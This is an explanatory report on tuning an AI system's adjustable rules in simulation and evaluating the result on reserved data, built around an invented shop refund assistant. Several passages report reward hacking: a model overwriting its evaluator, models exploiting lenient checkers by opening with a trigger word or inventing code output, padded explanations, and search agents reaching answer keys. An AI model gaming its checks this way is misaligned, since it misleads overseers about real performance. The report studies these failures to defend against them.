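# Tuning an AI system's decision rules in simulation and evaluating the result separately

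## The two loops, the score and the goal

Many AI systems consist of a trained model and a layer of adjustable rules around it. The model reads a message or estimates a probability, and the rules turn that output into an action. For example, a spam filter might have a rule that deletes every email its classifier rates above 0.9, a threshold that somebody chose. In a system built on a large language model (LLM), the rules can also include written instructions, spending limits, or a short program that selects which documents go into the model's input. Engineers have mostly set these rules by hand, but an automatic search can do it instead. The search runs the whole system through simulated situations, scores the results, changes the rules and tries again, keeping whichever rules score best.

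The score is only a proxy for what people want, and the simulated situations are only a proxy for real ones. The highest-scoring set of rules may be better than the others, or it may have scored well by luck, by fitting a quirk of the simulator, or by earning points in a way that helps nobody. To tell these cases apart, the people running the search need an evaluation that the search has not influenced.

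### What the search changes and what it leaves alone

From here on, "decision rule" means the adjustable part of an AI system that turns what the model perceives or predicts into an action. It excludes the model's weights, the numbers that training has already set. *Model-Based Deep Learning* (Shlezinger, Eldar and Boyd, 2022) uses the term more broadly, for any mapping from what the system observes to a decision, so a whole neural network counts as one. It calls choosing a rule's parameters "tuning".

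Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to decide refund requests, an invented example that this report will return to. An LLM with fixed weights reads the customer's messages, looks up the order, and produces a decision with a confidence between 0 and 1. Above a confidence threshold, the assistant decides alone, and below it a member of staff takes over. A spending cap limits how much the assistant may refund without approval. A paragraph of instructions covers the rest, such as what evidence to ask for. A candidate is one combination of threshold, cap and instructions that the search proposes and scores, such as a threshold of 0.8, a cap of £60 and one wording of the paragraph.

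The search tries each candidate on scenarios. A scenario is one simulated situation, with its starting conditions, other actors and random seed (a number that fixes the simulator's chance events so a run can be repeated). For the invented assistant, a second LLM plays a customer whose kettle arrived broken, or one who wants a refund for a coat worn all winter.

The process has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the policy, meaning the trained model as it chooses what to say or do next, acts within scenarios while the decision rules stay fixed. The outer loop changes the rules, treating a whole batch of completed runs as one measurement. It has no access to the model's weights and receives only scores and, in many recent systems, transcripts of the runs.

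Research on LLM agents has a name for the code and text around the model, the harness, and Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, write the outer loop's problem as

max over H of J(M, H), where J(M, H) = E[ r(τ, x) ].

Here M is the model, H the harness, x a task drawn from a distribution of tasks, τ the full record of one run on that task, and r the score for that record. Only H varies. *EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "inner loop" and "outer loop" for this arrangement. Its frozen model navigates and handles objects in simulated rooms. After each round an optimiser reads the records and proposes one revised harness, which replaces its parent only if its success rate on the search scenarios is higher.

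*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the outer loop gains from transcripts. Its proposer is a coding agent, an LLM that can read and edit files. The proposer browses a folder with the source code, scores and transcripts of every earlier candidate, then writes new candidates. The system checks that each one runs, scores it and saves the results. A typical run covers about 60 candidates, and the proposer never gets the test results. On a text-classification task, a proposer with only code and scores produced candidates with a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding LLM-written summaries raised the median only to 34.9%, while full transcripts raised it to 50.0%. Transcripts may help more because they include the step where a candidate went wrong, whereas a score shows only that it failed.

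### Training the weights instead

The main alternative is to train the model itself. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM system as having two sets of parameters, its prompts (the written instructions) and its weights, and changes only the prompts. An LLM reads transcripts from a small batch of tasks, identifies what went wrong and rewrites an instruction, and the new version is kept if it does better on the same batch. The paper compares this method with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that shifts the weights towards behaviour that earned higher scores. Across six tasks, the prompt search scored 6% higher on average and needed up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO's 24,000. This result should not be read as a general ranking, since *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites other comparisons in which the winner depends on the task. *Harness-1*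 (2026) does the reverse, using reinforcement learning to train a search agent's weights inside a given harness.

Tuning a model's harness without changing its weights mostly makes the system more dependable, on the evidence of Kim and colleagues. They let a model attempt each task many times before and after tuning, up to 64 times on text classification and up to 128 on tasks where the model looks things up or operates simulated apps. On LawBench, where the task is to predict criminal charges from a case description, tuning raised single-attempt success by about 25 percentage points, and about 21 of those came from tasks the untuned system already solved occasionally. Given 64 attempts, the tuned system led by only 3 points. Tuning did sometimes help with tasks the untuned system never solved. On one question that required looking up two articles in turn, the old harness repeated the question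 as its second query and never found the needed article in 128 runs. The tuned harness searched for the right person and found the article in 125.

Another advantage of tuned rules is that people can read them. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports on a prompt that GEPA had lengthened from 5 lines to 103. Inspection revealed what looked like details copied from the tuning tasks, and the prompt did worse on later tasks. Nobody could find such details by inspecting a model's weights. The effects of readable rules can still be hard to predict, however. Wahi notes that a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially while a long addition does very little.

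In some systems the inner loop learns as well. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues used an outer loop to evolve loss functions, the formulas that a learning agent tries to minimise. To score each formula, the inner loop trained an agent with it from the start and recorded how much reward the agent earned along the way. Each outer-loop measurement therefore included a full training run, yet the search still got through about 20,000 formulas in roughly 72 hours on 300 processors. The two-loop description still applies because the formula being tested stayed fixed within each measurement, even though the agent's weights changed constantly. The invented refund assistant is simpler because its model learns nothing during the search.

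### Two objectives

Searching for good behaviour in a simulator is much older than LLMs. Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan's *PEGASUS*, presented in 2000 and posted online in 2013, stands for "Policy Evaluation-of-Goodness And Search Using Scenarios". The method draws the simulator's random numbers in advance and treats them as part of the starting situation. Every policy is then tested on the same chance events, so a comparison between two policies no longer depends on which had the easier run.

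Control engineers developed a similar approach. Many controllers choose each action by solving a small optimisation problem, and Agrawal, Barratt and colleagues (2019) observe in *Learning Convex Optimization Control Policies* that engineers often adjust the weights in that problem by hand or with a crude grid search. *Code generation for solving and differentiating through convex optimization problems* (2025) describes a controller that, at each moment, picks the action u that minimises a loss ℓ(x, u, ω). The designer picks the parameters ω to minimise a different loss, measured over a complete simulation or a real experiment.

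People thus judge the rule by something other than what it optimises, and Shlezinger and colleagues build this separation into their general scheme. The tuning objective guides the choice of parameters, while the evaluation objective measures how the finished rule performs. The tuning objective is often a surrogate for the evaluation objective, simplified to make tuning feasible, whereas the evaluation may be as elaborate as having medical experts look at the resulting images. Their evaluation still takes place in simulation or on held-out data, so it does not directly measure what happens once the system is in use.

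The proxy score is the number the search maximises. The target is the outcome in real use that the people running the search care about. For the invented refund assistant, the proxy score is the share of simulated conversations that an LLM judge marks as resolved within six turns, and the target is the share of real cases that a later audit finds were decided correctly. The shop would settle for the proxy because the judge takes seconds and the audit takes weeks. But the proxy score could rise without the target improving, for instance if the assistant paid everyone who complained. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy score through behaviour that does not serve the target.

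### Three gaps between the score and the target

The search may freely use the scenarios in the tuning set, including their scores and transcripts. It may not use the other two sets. The team uses the scenarios in the checking set to decide when to stop tuning. It may check them only a limited number of times and sees a single number each time. The final set contains scenarios, measures or real cases that the team uses once, after finalizing the rules.

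Suppose the search on the invented refund assistant has ended and its best candidate scored 0.86 on the tuning set. How far is that from the share of real cases it will decide rightly? The following identity splits the distance into three parts:

tuning score − target value
= (tuning score − expected score in the simulator)
+ (expected score in the simulator − expected score in real use)
+ (expected score in real use − target value).

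The two middle quantities cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All four numbers belong to the same candidate, and "expected score" always means the expected proxy score. In the simulator, that is the average over every scenario the simulator could produce, including the many that the search never sampled.

The first bracket is selection bias, the amount by which the best observed score overstates that candidate's expected score. The search picks the candidate with the highest score, and among many candidates of similar quality, that one has usually had some luck. Rules fitted to details of the tuning scenarios, like the 103-line prompt, also increase this bracket. The second bracket is simulator error, the difference between a rule's expected proxy score in the simulator and in real use. The third is metric error, the difference between the expected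 proxy score in real use and the target value.

Suppose the hypothetical candidate has an expected score of 0.79 in the simulator and 0.74 with real customers, and the audit shows that it decided a fraction of 0.66 of its real cases correctly. The total gap of 0.20 then divides into the following parts, each with its own test.

| Gap | Size (invented example) | What the test keeps | What the test changes |
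|---|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | 0.86 − 0.79 = 0.07 | Simulator and judge | The scenarios: fresh ones from the same simulator |
| Simulator error | 0.79 − 0.74 = 0.05 | Judge | The world: another simulator or, better, real cases |
| Metric error | 0.74 − 0.66 = 0.08 | Real cases | The measure: the audit in place of the judge |

A test of one gap can miss the others completely. Wahi points out that testing on new inputs with the same biased judge can expose memorised cases, but will not reveal a shortcut that works on that judge for every input.

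Testing on fresh scenarios is the easiest of these checks and is fairly common. *HarnessFlow* (2026) selects the candidate with the highest observed validation score and then reports that candidate's score on a separate test set. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a search on 100 development cases followed by one evaluation of the frozen result, which scored 28.6% against 26.8% for the original harness. The fresh scenarios have to come from the same distribution, and small sets can differ in difficulty by chance. In Lee and colleagues' *EMHO*, tuning raised the larger model's navigation success from 54.7% to 67.3% on the search half and from 66.0% to 75.3% on the held-out half, gains of 12.6 and 9.3 points. The held-out half was easier even before tuning, so comparing only the tuned scores would wrongly suggest negative selection bias. The 9.3-point gain is itself probably an overestimate,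 because the held-out figure is the best over all the rounds of the search.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured simulator error in a setting close to that of the invented assistant. They took τ-bench, a benchmark in which an LLM agent serves airline and shop customers played by another LLM, and had 451 people play the customers instead, keeping the same agent and 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were more cooperative and volunteered more information. Simulator error can also make an agent look worse. The agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people, apparently because those models struggled to follow the role they had to play. Since the 451 people were acting out instructions,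 the 63.6% figure only approximates the agent's success rate in real use.

A second simulator is a weaker check than real cases. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) distinguishes two faults in a simulated user: showing behaviour that real users rarely show, and lacking behaviour that they do show. Two simulators may well share both faults. The judge must also stay the same when the simulator changes. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, used more detailed simulators to re-score genetic-circuit designs chosen with a low-compute one, and cautions that the simulators measured different physical properties. A gap between two simulators' scores therefore combines the effect of modelling the same objective better with the effect of measuring a different objective. This report calls the first simulator error and the second metric error.

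Metric error can be small even when a measure is unreliable, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. When people played the customers in τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that they considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check successful, and 33% of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. If 63.6% of conversations passed, the check and the customers disagreed on nearly half of all conversations, yet their overall success rates differed by only about five points. An audit should therefore compare verdicts case by case as well as in total.

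The subtraction also requires both figures to be on the same scale. In the invented example, the judge's figure and the audit's are both shares of cases between 0 and 1, and the shop intends a "resolved" conversation to count as one correctly decided case. If the shop had stated its target in pounds lost to wrongful refunds, it would have to convert one measure into the other before the third bracket meant anything. Wahi gives the same warning about the gap between a proxy and a true reward, which changes if someone changes the proxy's units or adds a constant to it.

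However, a constant offset does not harm the search itself. If the judge scored every candidate 0.08 too high, the ranking would be right and the search would still pick the best one. Errors that differ between candidates do harm the search, because a search for the highest score tends to find candidates whose scores are inflated. More search pressure, which means optimising the proxy harder (by trying more candidates, for example), gives the search more chances to find them. This is a reason to measure the gaps for the old rules too. If metric error was 0.08 both before and after the search, the judge scores the old and new rules too high alike. If it rose from 0.01 to 0.08, the search has probably found something that the judge overrates.

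*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds how much the last two gaps can worsen the choice when a selector simulates each option for H steps and then evaluates the result. If each simulated step can be wrong by at most ε_sim (as a difference in probabilities) and the evaluation by at most ε_eval, the estimated value of any option is off by at most ε = min(1, H·ε_sim) + ε_eval, and the chosen option falls short of the best one by at most 2ε. Over six steps, a 2% error per step allows a simulation error of up to 12%. For the invented assistant, even if simulator and metric error together never exceeded 0.13 for any candidate, the search could have passed over one whose real value was up to 0.26 higher. The identity alone cannot establish the 0.13 limit, because it measures the gaps for one candidate and the bound needs a limit that holds for all of them.

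## Choosing which rules to tune and how to score them

An error bound that covers every candidate is easier to establish when there are few candidates and they behave similarly. The number of candidates and how similarly they behave both depend on which rules the search may change.

### Four kinds of adjustable rule

The simplest rule to tune is a number, such as the refund assistant's confidence threshold. A system may also use a set of weights. The shop in the invented example could add a risk score, with points for the order's value, the customer's past refunds and the age of the account, and send requests with high totals to staff. Written instructions and code give the search far more possible rules to try.

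| Rule | Possible settings | What one small change affects | Can a person read it? | New behaviour within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | About 100, in steps of 0.01 | Cases close to the threshold | Yes, and its effect is clear too | None, only more or fewer handoffs |
| Weights in a score | 100,000 for five weights with ten levels each | Cases whose totals are close to the cutoff | Each weight is clear, but they interact | New trade-offs among the listed features |
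| Written instructions | About 10^470 for 100 tokens | Possibly every conversation | The words are clear, the effect often is not | Anything the model can do with its current tools |
| Code | No practical limit | Anything from nothing to a crash | A programmer can, if it is short | New lookups, loops, memory and calls to other programs |

The figure for instructions assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of the possible instructions are gibberish, and a search that tries a few dozen sensible ones leaves almost all the rest untested.

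Chance also affects comparisons more for some kinds of rule than for others. Moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.82 doesn't change the model's replies, so only conversations where its confidence lies between those values can end differently. If 6 of 200 simulated conversations fall in that range, the other 194 add no random variation to the difference between the two scores, provided the model and the simulator repeat their random choices. Rewording an instruction, however, can change the assistant's opening message. The simulated customer then answers differently, and the two runs soon share little except the starting situation. Drawing the random numbers in advance, as PEGASUS does, cancels much less of the random variation in this case, so the search needs more scenarios to detect a gain of the same size.

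An LLM computes each word of its reply from all the text before it, so one line of instructions can affect every message in every conversation. Changing "may ask for a photo" to "must ask for a photo" could alter thousands of messages. Even an edit that preserves the meaning can change the output. In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had an LLM grade 250 conversations from 1 to 10, then put the same grading criteria in a different order. After the reordering, 15.9% of the grades changed by more than the one-point tolerance, compared with 4.0% when the LLM graded the same material again without reordering. One conversation's grade fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

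Limiting the number of edits is therefore a poor way to limit changes in behaviour. Wahi points out that one edit can replace a large block of text, and that many small edits add up. He gives a bound that does work, but it needs a measure of behaviour:

|g(new) − g(old)| ≤ M × √(d/2)

Here g is the amount by which the proxy score overstates true quality, and M is the width of the range of possible scoring errors on one output. The KL divergence, d, measures how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the old one, and it can't be calculated by counting changed words. For a judge that passes or fails each conversation, M is at most 2, so if d is 0.005, g can change by at most 0.10.

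A small search space does not guarantee good results either. Wahi analysed a hypothetical system with five possible outputs and an average true quality of 0.31. One optimiser could adjust only a single number within limits, while another drew up to 4,096 outputs and kept the one with the highest proxy score. When the proxy overrated two rare, poor outputs, the single-number optimiser reached a true quality of 0.60, while the other fell towards 0.10. But when the proxy overrated an output that was already common, the single-number optimiser's true quality fell to 0.04, even though its proxy score was 0.87. Tuning only a threshold may keep the search away from rare outputs that the proxy overrates, but it can still favour common ones.

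### What stays outside the search

The search should not be able to change the system's permissions, safety limits, scorer or parser, the program that turns the model's text into an action, such as a payment of £40. Changes to these parts can raise the score without improving any decisions.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty scorers, most of which supply the reward when training an LLM. In one study, a small model could overwrite its own evaluator. By the end, 99.9% of its attempts exploited this, and it solved 1.2% of the programming problems. Parsing needs the same caution. Another study rewrote correct maths answers in mathematically identical forms and found that four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. A search that controlled those settings could raise its score on such answers by about 40 percentage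 points without changing any of the answers.

Wahi warns against treating a change that grants access to files as a minor text edit if its main effect is to expose the answer key. The invented refund assistant, for example, should not be able to access the files where the shop records the right decision for each scenario. A candidate whose output the parser cannot read should fail before any judge scores it.

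A safety limit and a tunable rule can apply to the same quantity. For example, the search may adjust the assistant's spending cap, but only below a £100 ceiling that the payment system enforces. Changing the assistant's instructions cannot raise that ceiling, because the payment system does not read them. Such restrictions do not necessarily make the system worse at its job. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, hardening the graders of LLM agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success unchanged.

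People can still revise the fixed parts between searches. If they change the scorer, they have to rescore the old rules before comparing them with new ones.

### Building the refund score

An LLM judge checks each transcript against the refund policy to determine whether the assistant reached the decision the policy requires. The shop's score is the share of conversations that pass this check within six turns. Without the limit, a correct decision would count the same after thirty turns as after three.

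Handoffs need their own scoring rule. If every handoff counted as resolved, the search could raise the confidence threshold to 1 and leave all the work to staff. If no handoff counted, the scoring would favor lowering the threshold to 0. The shop therefore marks in advance which scenarios need a person and counts a handoff as resolved only in those.

Some errors are unacceptable however rare they are. Suppose the shop has one of these, paying a refund to someone other than the buyer. The simulator can detect it without a judge, since it records who placed each order. The shop could add this error and a bonus for speed to the score as a weighted sum:

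score = R + 0.05 × (6 − T) − 2 × F

R is the share of conversations resolved, T is the average number of turns, and F is the share in which the assistant pays the wrong person. In an invented example, candidate A checks the customer's identity, and candidate B skips that check and saves half a turn on average.

| Candidate | R | T | F | Weighted sum | If F must be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, checks identity | 0.80 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.900 | Eligible |
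| B, skips the check | 0.80 | 3.5 | 0.01 | 0.905 | Rejected |

Under the sum, B wins even though it pays the wrong person in one conversation out of a hundred. Saving half a turn adds 0.025 to the score, which outweighs the penalty for any error rate below 1.25%. Raising the penalty from 2 to 20 would lower that threshold to 0.125%, but no finite penalty would lower it to zero. With a hard constraint, the search considers only candidates with F = 0 and maximises the rest of the score among them, so it rejects B however fast B is.

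The constraint applies only to observed errors. A candidate that makes none in 300 independent conversations could still have a true error rate close to 1% (the usual 95% upper limit is about 3/300), so the shop should also make the payment system block any refund without a passed identity check. Weighted sums are still useful for goals the shop is willing to trade off against each other, provided someone has considered how much of one is worth giving up for another. Here the shop keeps the constraint and drops the speed bonus, because the six-turn limit already covers speed.

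The shop might also want to include politeness in the score. If the judge gives every candidate 0.98 for politeness, that score can't help the search choose between them, however much customers value politeness. If the scores differ only by chance, including them makes the ranking less reliable. The shop can check for both problems by scoring a few very different candidates before the search. If the politeness scores barely differ, the shop can set a minimum score instead, which would still exclude a rude candidate.

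In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM to explain decisions made by access-control rules. Each rule allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A program can compute exactly which features mattered, so they had a true score for every explanation, even when they trained the model on a worse score. One of the worse scores rewarded only the right decision word. Almost every attempt soon got full marks, so the score was nearly constant and 137 of 150 training steps provided no learning signal. The true score fell slightly, from 0.731 to 0.714. Training on the true score raised it to 0.871.

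Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the general problem as compression. A score reduces many qualities to one number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. Their example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that are scored equally. A search guided by that score will not favour the proof and will settle on whichever is easier to produce.

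### Testing the score before the search

Staff can label some transcripts and count how often the judge agrees, but this tests the judge only on the kinds of conversation the present assistant produces, and the search will move to other kinds. The count also treats all disagreements alike, while the search depends on how the judge ranks candidates. A judge that is nearly always right can still badly overrate one kind of candidate.

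Arunkumar and colleagues tested their scorers on ranking before any training. For 60 requests they generated explanations of known quality, including faithful ones, partial ones, ones padded with irrelevant features, bare ones with no reasons, and ones with the wrong decision. They then took pairs of unequal true quality and computed

selection error = P(the worse text scores higher) + ½ × P(the two tie).

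A perfect scorer gets 0 and a coin flip gets 0.5. The results for six of the scorers were as follows.

| What the scorer rewards | Average distance from true score | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| The right decision word only | 0.629 | 0.504 |
| Citing enough features to fix the decision | 0.239 | 0.208 |
| Citing the true reasons, with no penalty for extras | 0.090 | 0.132 |
| The true score, but with some features merged into one group | 0.076 | 0.048 |
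| The true score, with 5% of features misread at random | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| The true score, with 30% of features misread at random | 0.271 | 0.308 |

The scorer with no penalty for extra features and the one with merged features had about the same average error, but the first misranked nearly three times as many pairs. The difference showed up in training. A model rewarded for citing enough features padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three had determined the outcome. Its proxy score reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the scorer that had no penalty for extra features also led to padding, and ended with a proxy score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

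Selection error alone did not predict this outcome. Heavy random misreading had a higher selection error than every scorer except the one that checked only the decision word, yet it weakened learning without causing padding. Arunkumar and colleagues also recorded whether each scorer tended to overrate texts, and ran a short pilot to see how often its score hit the maximum. Together, the three measures predicted what kind of failure each scorer would produce, but the size of the damage was harder to predict. The scorer that rewarded citing enough features lowered true quality in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven, but the amount varied and five attempts to explain the variation failed. These experiments trained the weights of small models on one kind of task, so for a search over rules they support the test more strongly than the specific numbers.

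To apply the test to the invented refund assistant, the shop writes some candidates that are meant to be bad. One refunds everyone, another politely refuses everyone, and a third ends each message by declaring the case fully resolved. The shop runs them on the tuning scenarios alongside the current rules and a few good-faith variations. If the candidate that refunds everyone outscores the current rules, the shop needs to fix the score before starting the search. It should compare each candidate's average score over many conversations, because the search will compare those averages too.

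Stress tests of the judge work on single items. Hassell and colleagues built a tool that edits the judge's instructions or the material it grades. Harmless edits, such as swapping the order of two answers, should not change the verdict, and damaging edits should lower it. An LLM writes many of the edits, and a second LLM checks that each does what it should. Hassell and colleagues used the tool to test three judges on three tasks.

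On maths answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the correct verdict at least 98% of the time, yet it failed to mark down between a third and a half of the damaged items. Gemma 3 4B was about 90% accurate and caught about one damaged item in ten. Consistency on repeated runs was also a poor guide to reliability. When Gemma chose the better of two answers, its choice changed in at most 0.4% of repeats but in 14% to 16% of cases after harmless edits. The detection figures are rough, since switching the LLM that wrote the edits moved them by 7.5 points on average, compared with 0.5 points for the harmless-edit figures. A judge that passes all these tests may still consistently apply the wrong criteria.

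### When an LLM can be the judge

A program should check whatever it can check reliably, such as whether the payee is the buyer. A program can less easily judge whether the assistant asked for reasonable evidence, and an LLM may be the only judge of that fast enough for a search.

LLM judges usually err towards accepting, according to Gupta and Joshi. In one study of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Exceptions include a scoring model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

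How much harm these errors do to a search depends on whether they are random. If a judge passes a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong decisions and fails a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones, regardless of anything else about the conversation, a candidate's expected score is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × (share decided correctly).

When a judge makes random errors, a candidate's expected score still rises with the share of cases it decides correctly, as long as the judge's two error rates add up to less than 1. If the refund assistant's judge marks 10% of correct decisions wrong and 10% of wrong decisions correct, candidates that decide 70% and 75% of cases correctly get expected scores of 0.66 and 0.70. The order is preserved, but the difference shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04, and detecting it as reliably takes about 1.7 times as many conversations. Random errors also make it more likely that a candidate wins by luck, but running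 more conversations reduces that problem.

Suppose another judge is perfect except that it passes any conversation in which the assistant says the case is fully resolved. The present rules decide 70% of cases correctly, and the assistant says this in 2% of the wrongly decided ones, so the judge is wrong in only 0.6% of conversations and would do very well in an agreement test. But a candidate that instructs the assistant to say it every time scores 1.00, even if it decides only 60% of cases correctly. Running more conversations would only make the search more likely to choose the wrong candidate. The judge that errs at random agrees with the truth far less often but is much safer to search against.

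Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found the same contrast by adding errors to a perfect checker of arithmetic. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on the model's final performance. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word, mostly kept its correct reasoning, and stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write out code and invent the result of running it. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker. The checker's initial error rate did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

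Too much random error in the rewards can also disrupt training. Gupta and Joshi cite one model whose training collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, though another kept learning well at 40%. Their review also concerns training, where a model must happen to produce a word that raises its score before the reward can reinforce it. An LLM that rewrites instructions after reading successful transcripts could presumably copy such a word straight into the rules. Wahi describes a similar case in a production system, where a revised prompt scored higher by using the judge's vocabulary.

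A stronger judge helps. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model learned to write programs using rewards from an LLM judge, while real tests measured its true performance. Test performance peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 when the tests supplied the reward. The smaller judge's scores kept rising while test performance declined. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, so the difference came from the incorrect programs they accepted. Each result comes from a single run.

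However, accuracy alone does not show whether a judge is good enough. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than it was at the start, while those at 92% or more improved it. In another, a far more accurate checker added only 0.8 points. The LLM judge that Arunkumar and colleagues tried did no harm because it preserved the ranking. An LLM is an acceptable scorer for a search if it ranks the deliberately bad candidates where people do and if harmless edits rarely change its verdicts. Adding judges is a weaker safeguard than it appears, since they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

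Even a judge that passes these tests needs rechecking during the search. Gupta and Joshi report that one LLM checker rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, probably because a strong model's mistakes are more plausible. For the refund assistant, staff would label some transcripts from the leading candidates as the search continues. They should count wrongful passes separately from wrongful fails, because a search can come to favor rules that produce wrongful passes.

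## Reserving the evaluation before the search begins

A sound score can still mislead if the team computes it on cases that the search has already learned from. The shop in the invented example therefore sets cases aside before the search starts, when nobody has a favourite candidate to defend. It works in this order:

1. Sort the scenarios into families, each holding every variation on one underlying situation.
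2. Assign whole families at random to the tuning set, the checking set or the final set.
3. Freeze the split by storing the three lists, with a date, where the people and programs running the search cannot edit them.
4. Write down the release criterion, meaning the result on the final set that would justify replacing the old rules.
5. Fix how many times anyone may consult the checking set. The shop chooses ten.

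To meet the shop's criterion, the new rules must decide more final-set cases correctly than the old rules, by a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level, and must never pay the wrong person. The shop also decides in advance what happens if the new rules fail. It cannot adjust them and try the same final set again, because the adjustment would depend on the first result. It would need a new final set, though it could add the old one to the tuning set.

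### Why whole families stay together

Suppose the shop's generator starts from 100 situations and makes 20 versions of each by changing the random seed, the customer's name and the product, so that a leaking kettle in one version is a leaking coffee machine in another. If the shop splits these 2,000 scenarios by seed, nearly every situation ends up in all three sets. Based on the tuning transcripts, the search adds an instruction to refund leaking appliances without asking for a photo, which happens to be right in every version. The instruction therefore raises the score on the reserved versions too. A scenario in which the customer dropped the kettle would expose the mistake, but if the generator never produced that situation, or produced it only in the tuning set, the reserved sets cannot show how the assistant handles something new.

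Partial overlap also inflates the final score. Suppose a candidate decides 90% of cases correctly in situations it was tuned on and 70% in new ones. If 30% of the final set consists of near-duplicates of tuning scenarios, the candidate scores 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.76. That overstates its performance on new situations by six points, which is more than the five-point improvement the shop hopes to detect.

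A family of scenarios should include paraphrases, translations, versions with different prices, and all scenarios written from the same real complaint. After the split, a program can search for similar texts in different sets, and a person can read the closest pairs. Text similarity alone will miss some duplicates, since scenarios about a torn coat and a cracked phone can pose the same problem under the refund policy.

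Splitting by family has two drawbacks. With few families, one set can easily turn out harder than another, so the shop runs both the old and the new rules on every set. The split also measures performance on unfamiliar situations, whereas most real customers may bring familiar ones. The shop can hold back some versions of the tuning families and report the score on them separately, as long as nobody mistakes it for the final result.

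### Who may see what

| | Tuning set | Checking set | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search | Scores and transcripts | Nothing, except an order to stop | Nothing |
| The operator, who runs the search | Scores and transcripts | One average score per look, for at most ten looks | The result, once the rules are final |
| The evaluator, who proposes no changes | Everything | Everything | Everything |

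The evaluator can be a colleague from another team or a program that returns only an average. The operator sees no transcripts from the checking set because even one can show them exactly which instruction would have fixed a failure, while they can learn very little from an average over many scenarios.

Restrictions on access to the final set should cover people as well as the search program. An engineer who reads the final-set failures and later suggests a new wording has passed on information from that set, even without mentioning any case. When the proposer is a coding agent that browses folders, telling it not to open the reserved files is weak protection. The shop should store those files, the judge's notes and the logs of reserved runs where the agent has no permission to read them.

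Leaks can still happen, and canary cases help to detect them. A canary is a case that a system shouldn't be able to pass without access to the answer, so a pass suggests a leak. In the invented example, the shop adds a scenario whose answer key requires the assistant to quote the approval code 7Q4-19K, which appears nowhere in the conversation, the order record or the refund policy. An assistant that quotes the code almost certainly got it from the answer key, directly or through the search. If the shop uses a different code in each set, it can also tell which set leaked.

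A program should check for the code, because an LLM judge might pass a canary for some other reason, such as a confident closing message. The shop leaves canaries out of the average score and shows their results only to the evaluator. A failed canary does not prove that the set is secure, because the search could have read the other scenarios without copying the code. Canaries also cannot detect near-duplicates.

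### How many scenarios to reserve

The final set has to be large enough to detect the improvement that matters. Suppose the old rules decide about 70% of cases correctly and the shop wants to detect a rise of 5 points. It uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The true difference must then be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% power.

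If the two rules see different scenarios, each result is a pass or a fail with variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the variances of the two averages add up. The number of scenarios per rule is

n = 2.8² × (0.21 + 0.21) / 0.05² ≈ 1,300.

Using the slightly smaller variance at 75% for the new rules would give about 1,250.

If both rules see the same scenarios, only those where they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 15%, with the new rules right and the old ones wrong in 10%, and the reverse in 5%. Score each scenario +1, −1 or 0 accordingly. The average is 0.05 and the variance is 0.15 − 0.05², so

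n = 2.8² × (0.15 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 460.

The shop then needs about 920 runs in total, compared with 2,600 for separate scenarios. It can estimate the disagreement rate from the tuning set. The rate is likely to be lower for a changed threshold than for reworded instructions. At 30% disagreement, the shop would need about 930 scenarios. Detecting a rise of 2.5 points instead of 5 takes roughly four times as many scenarios.

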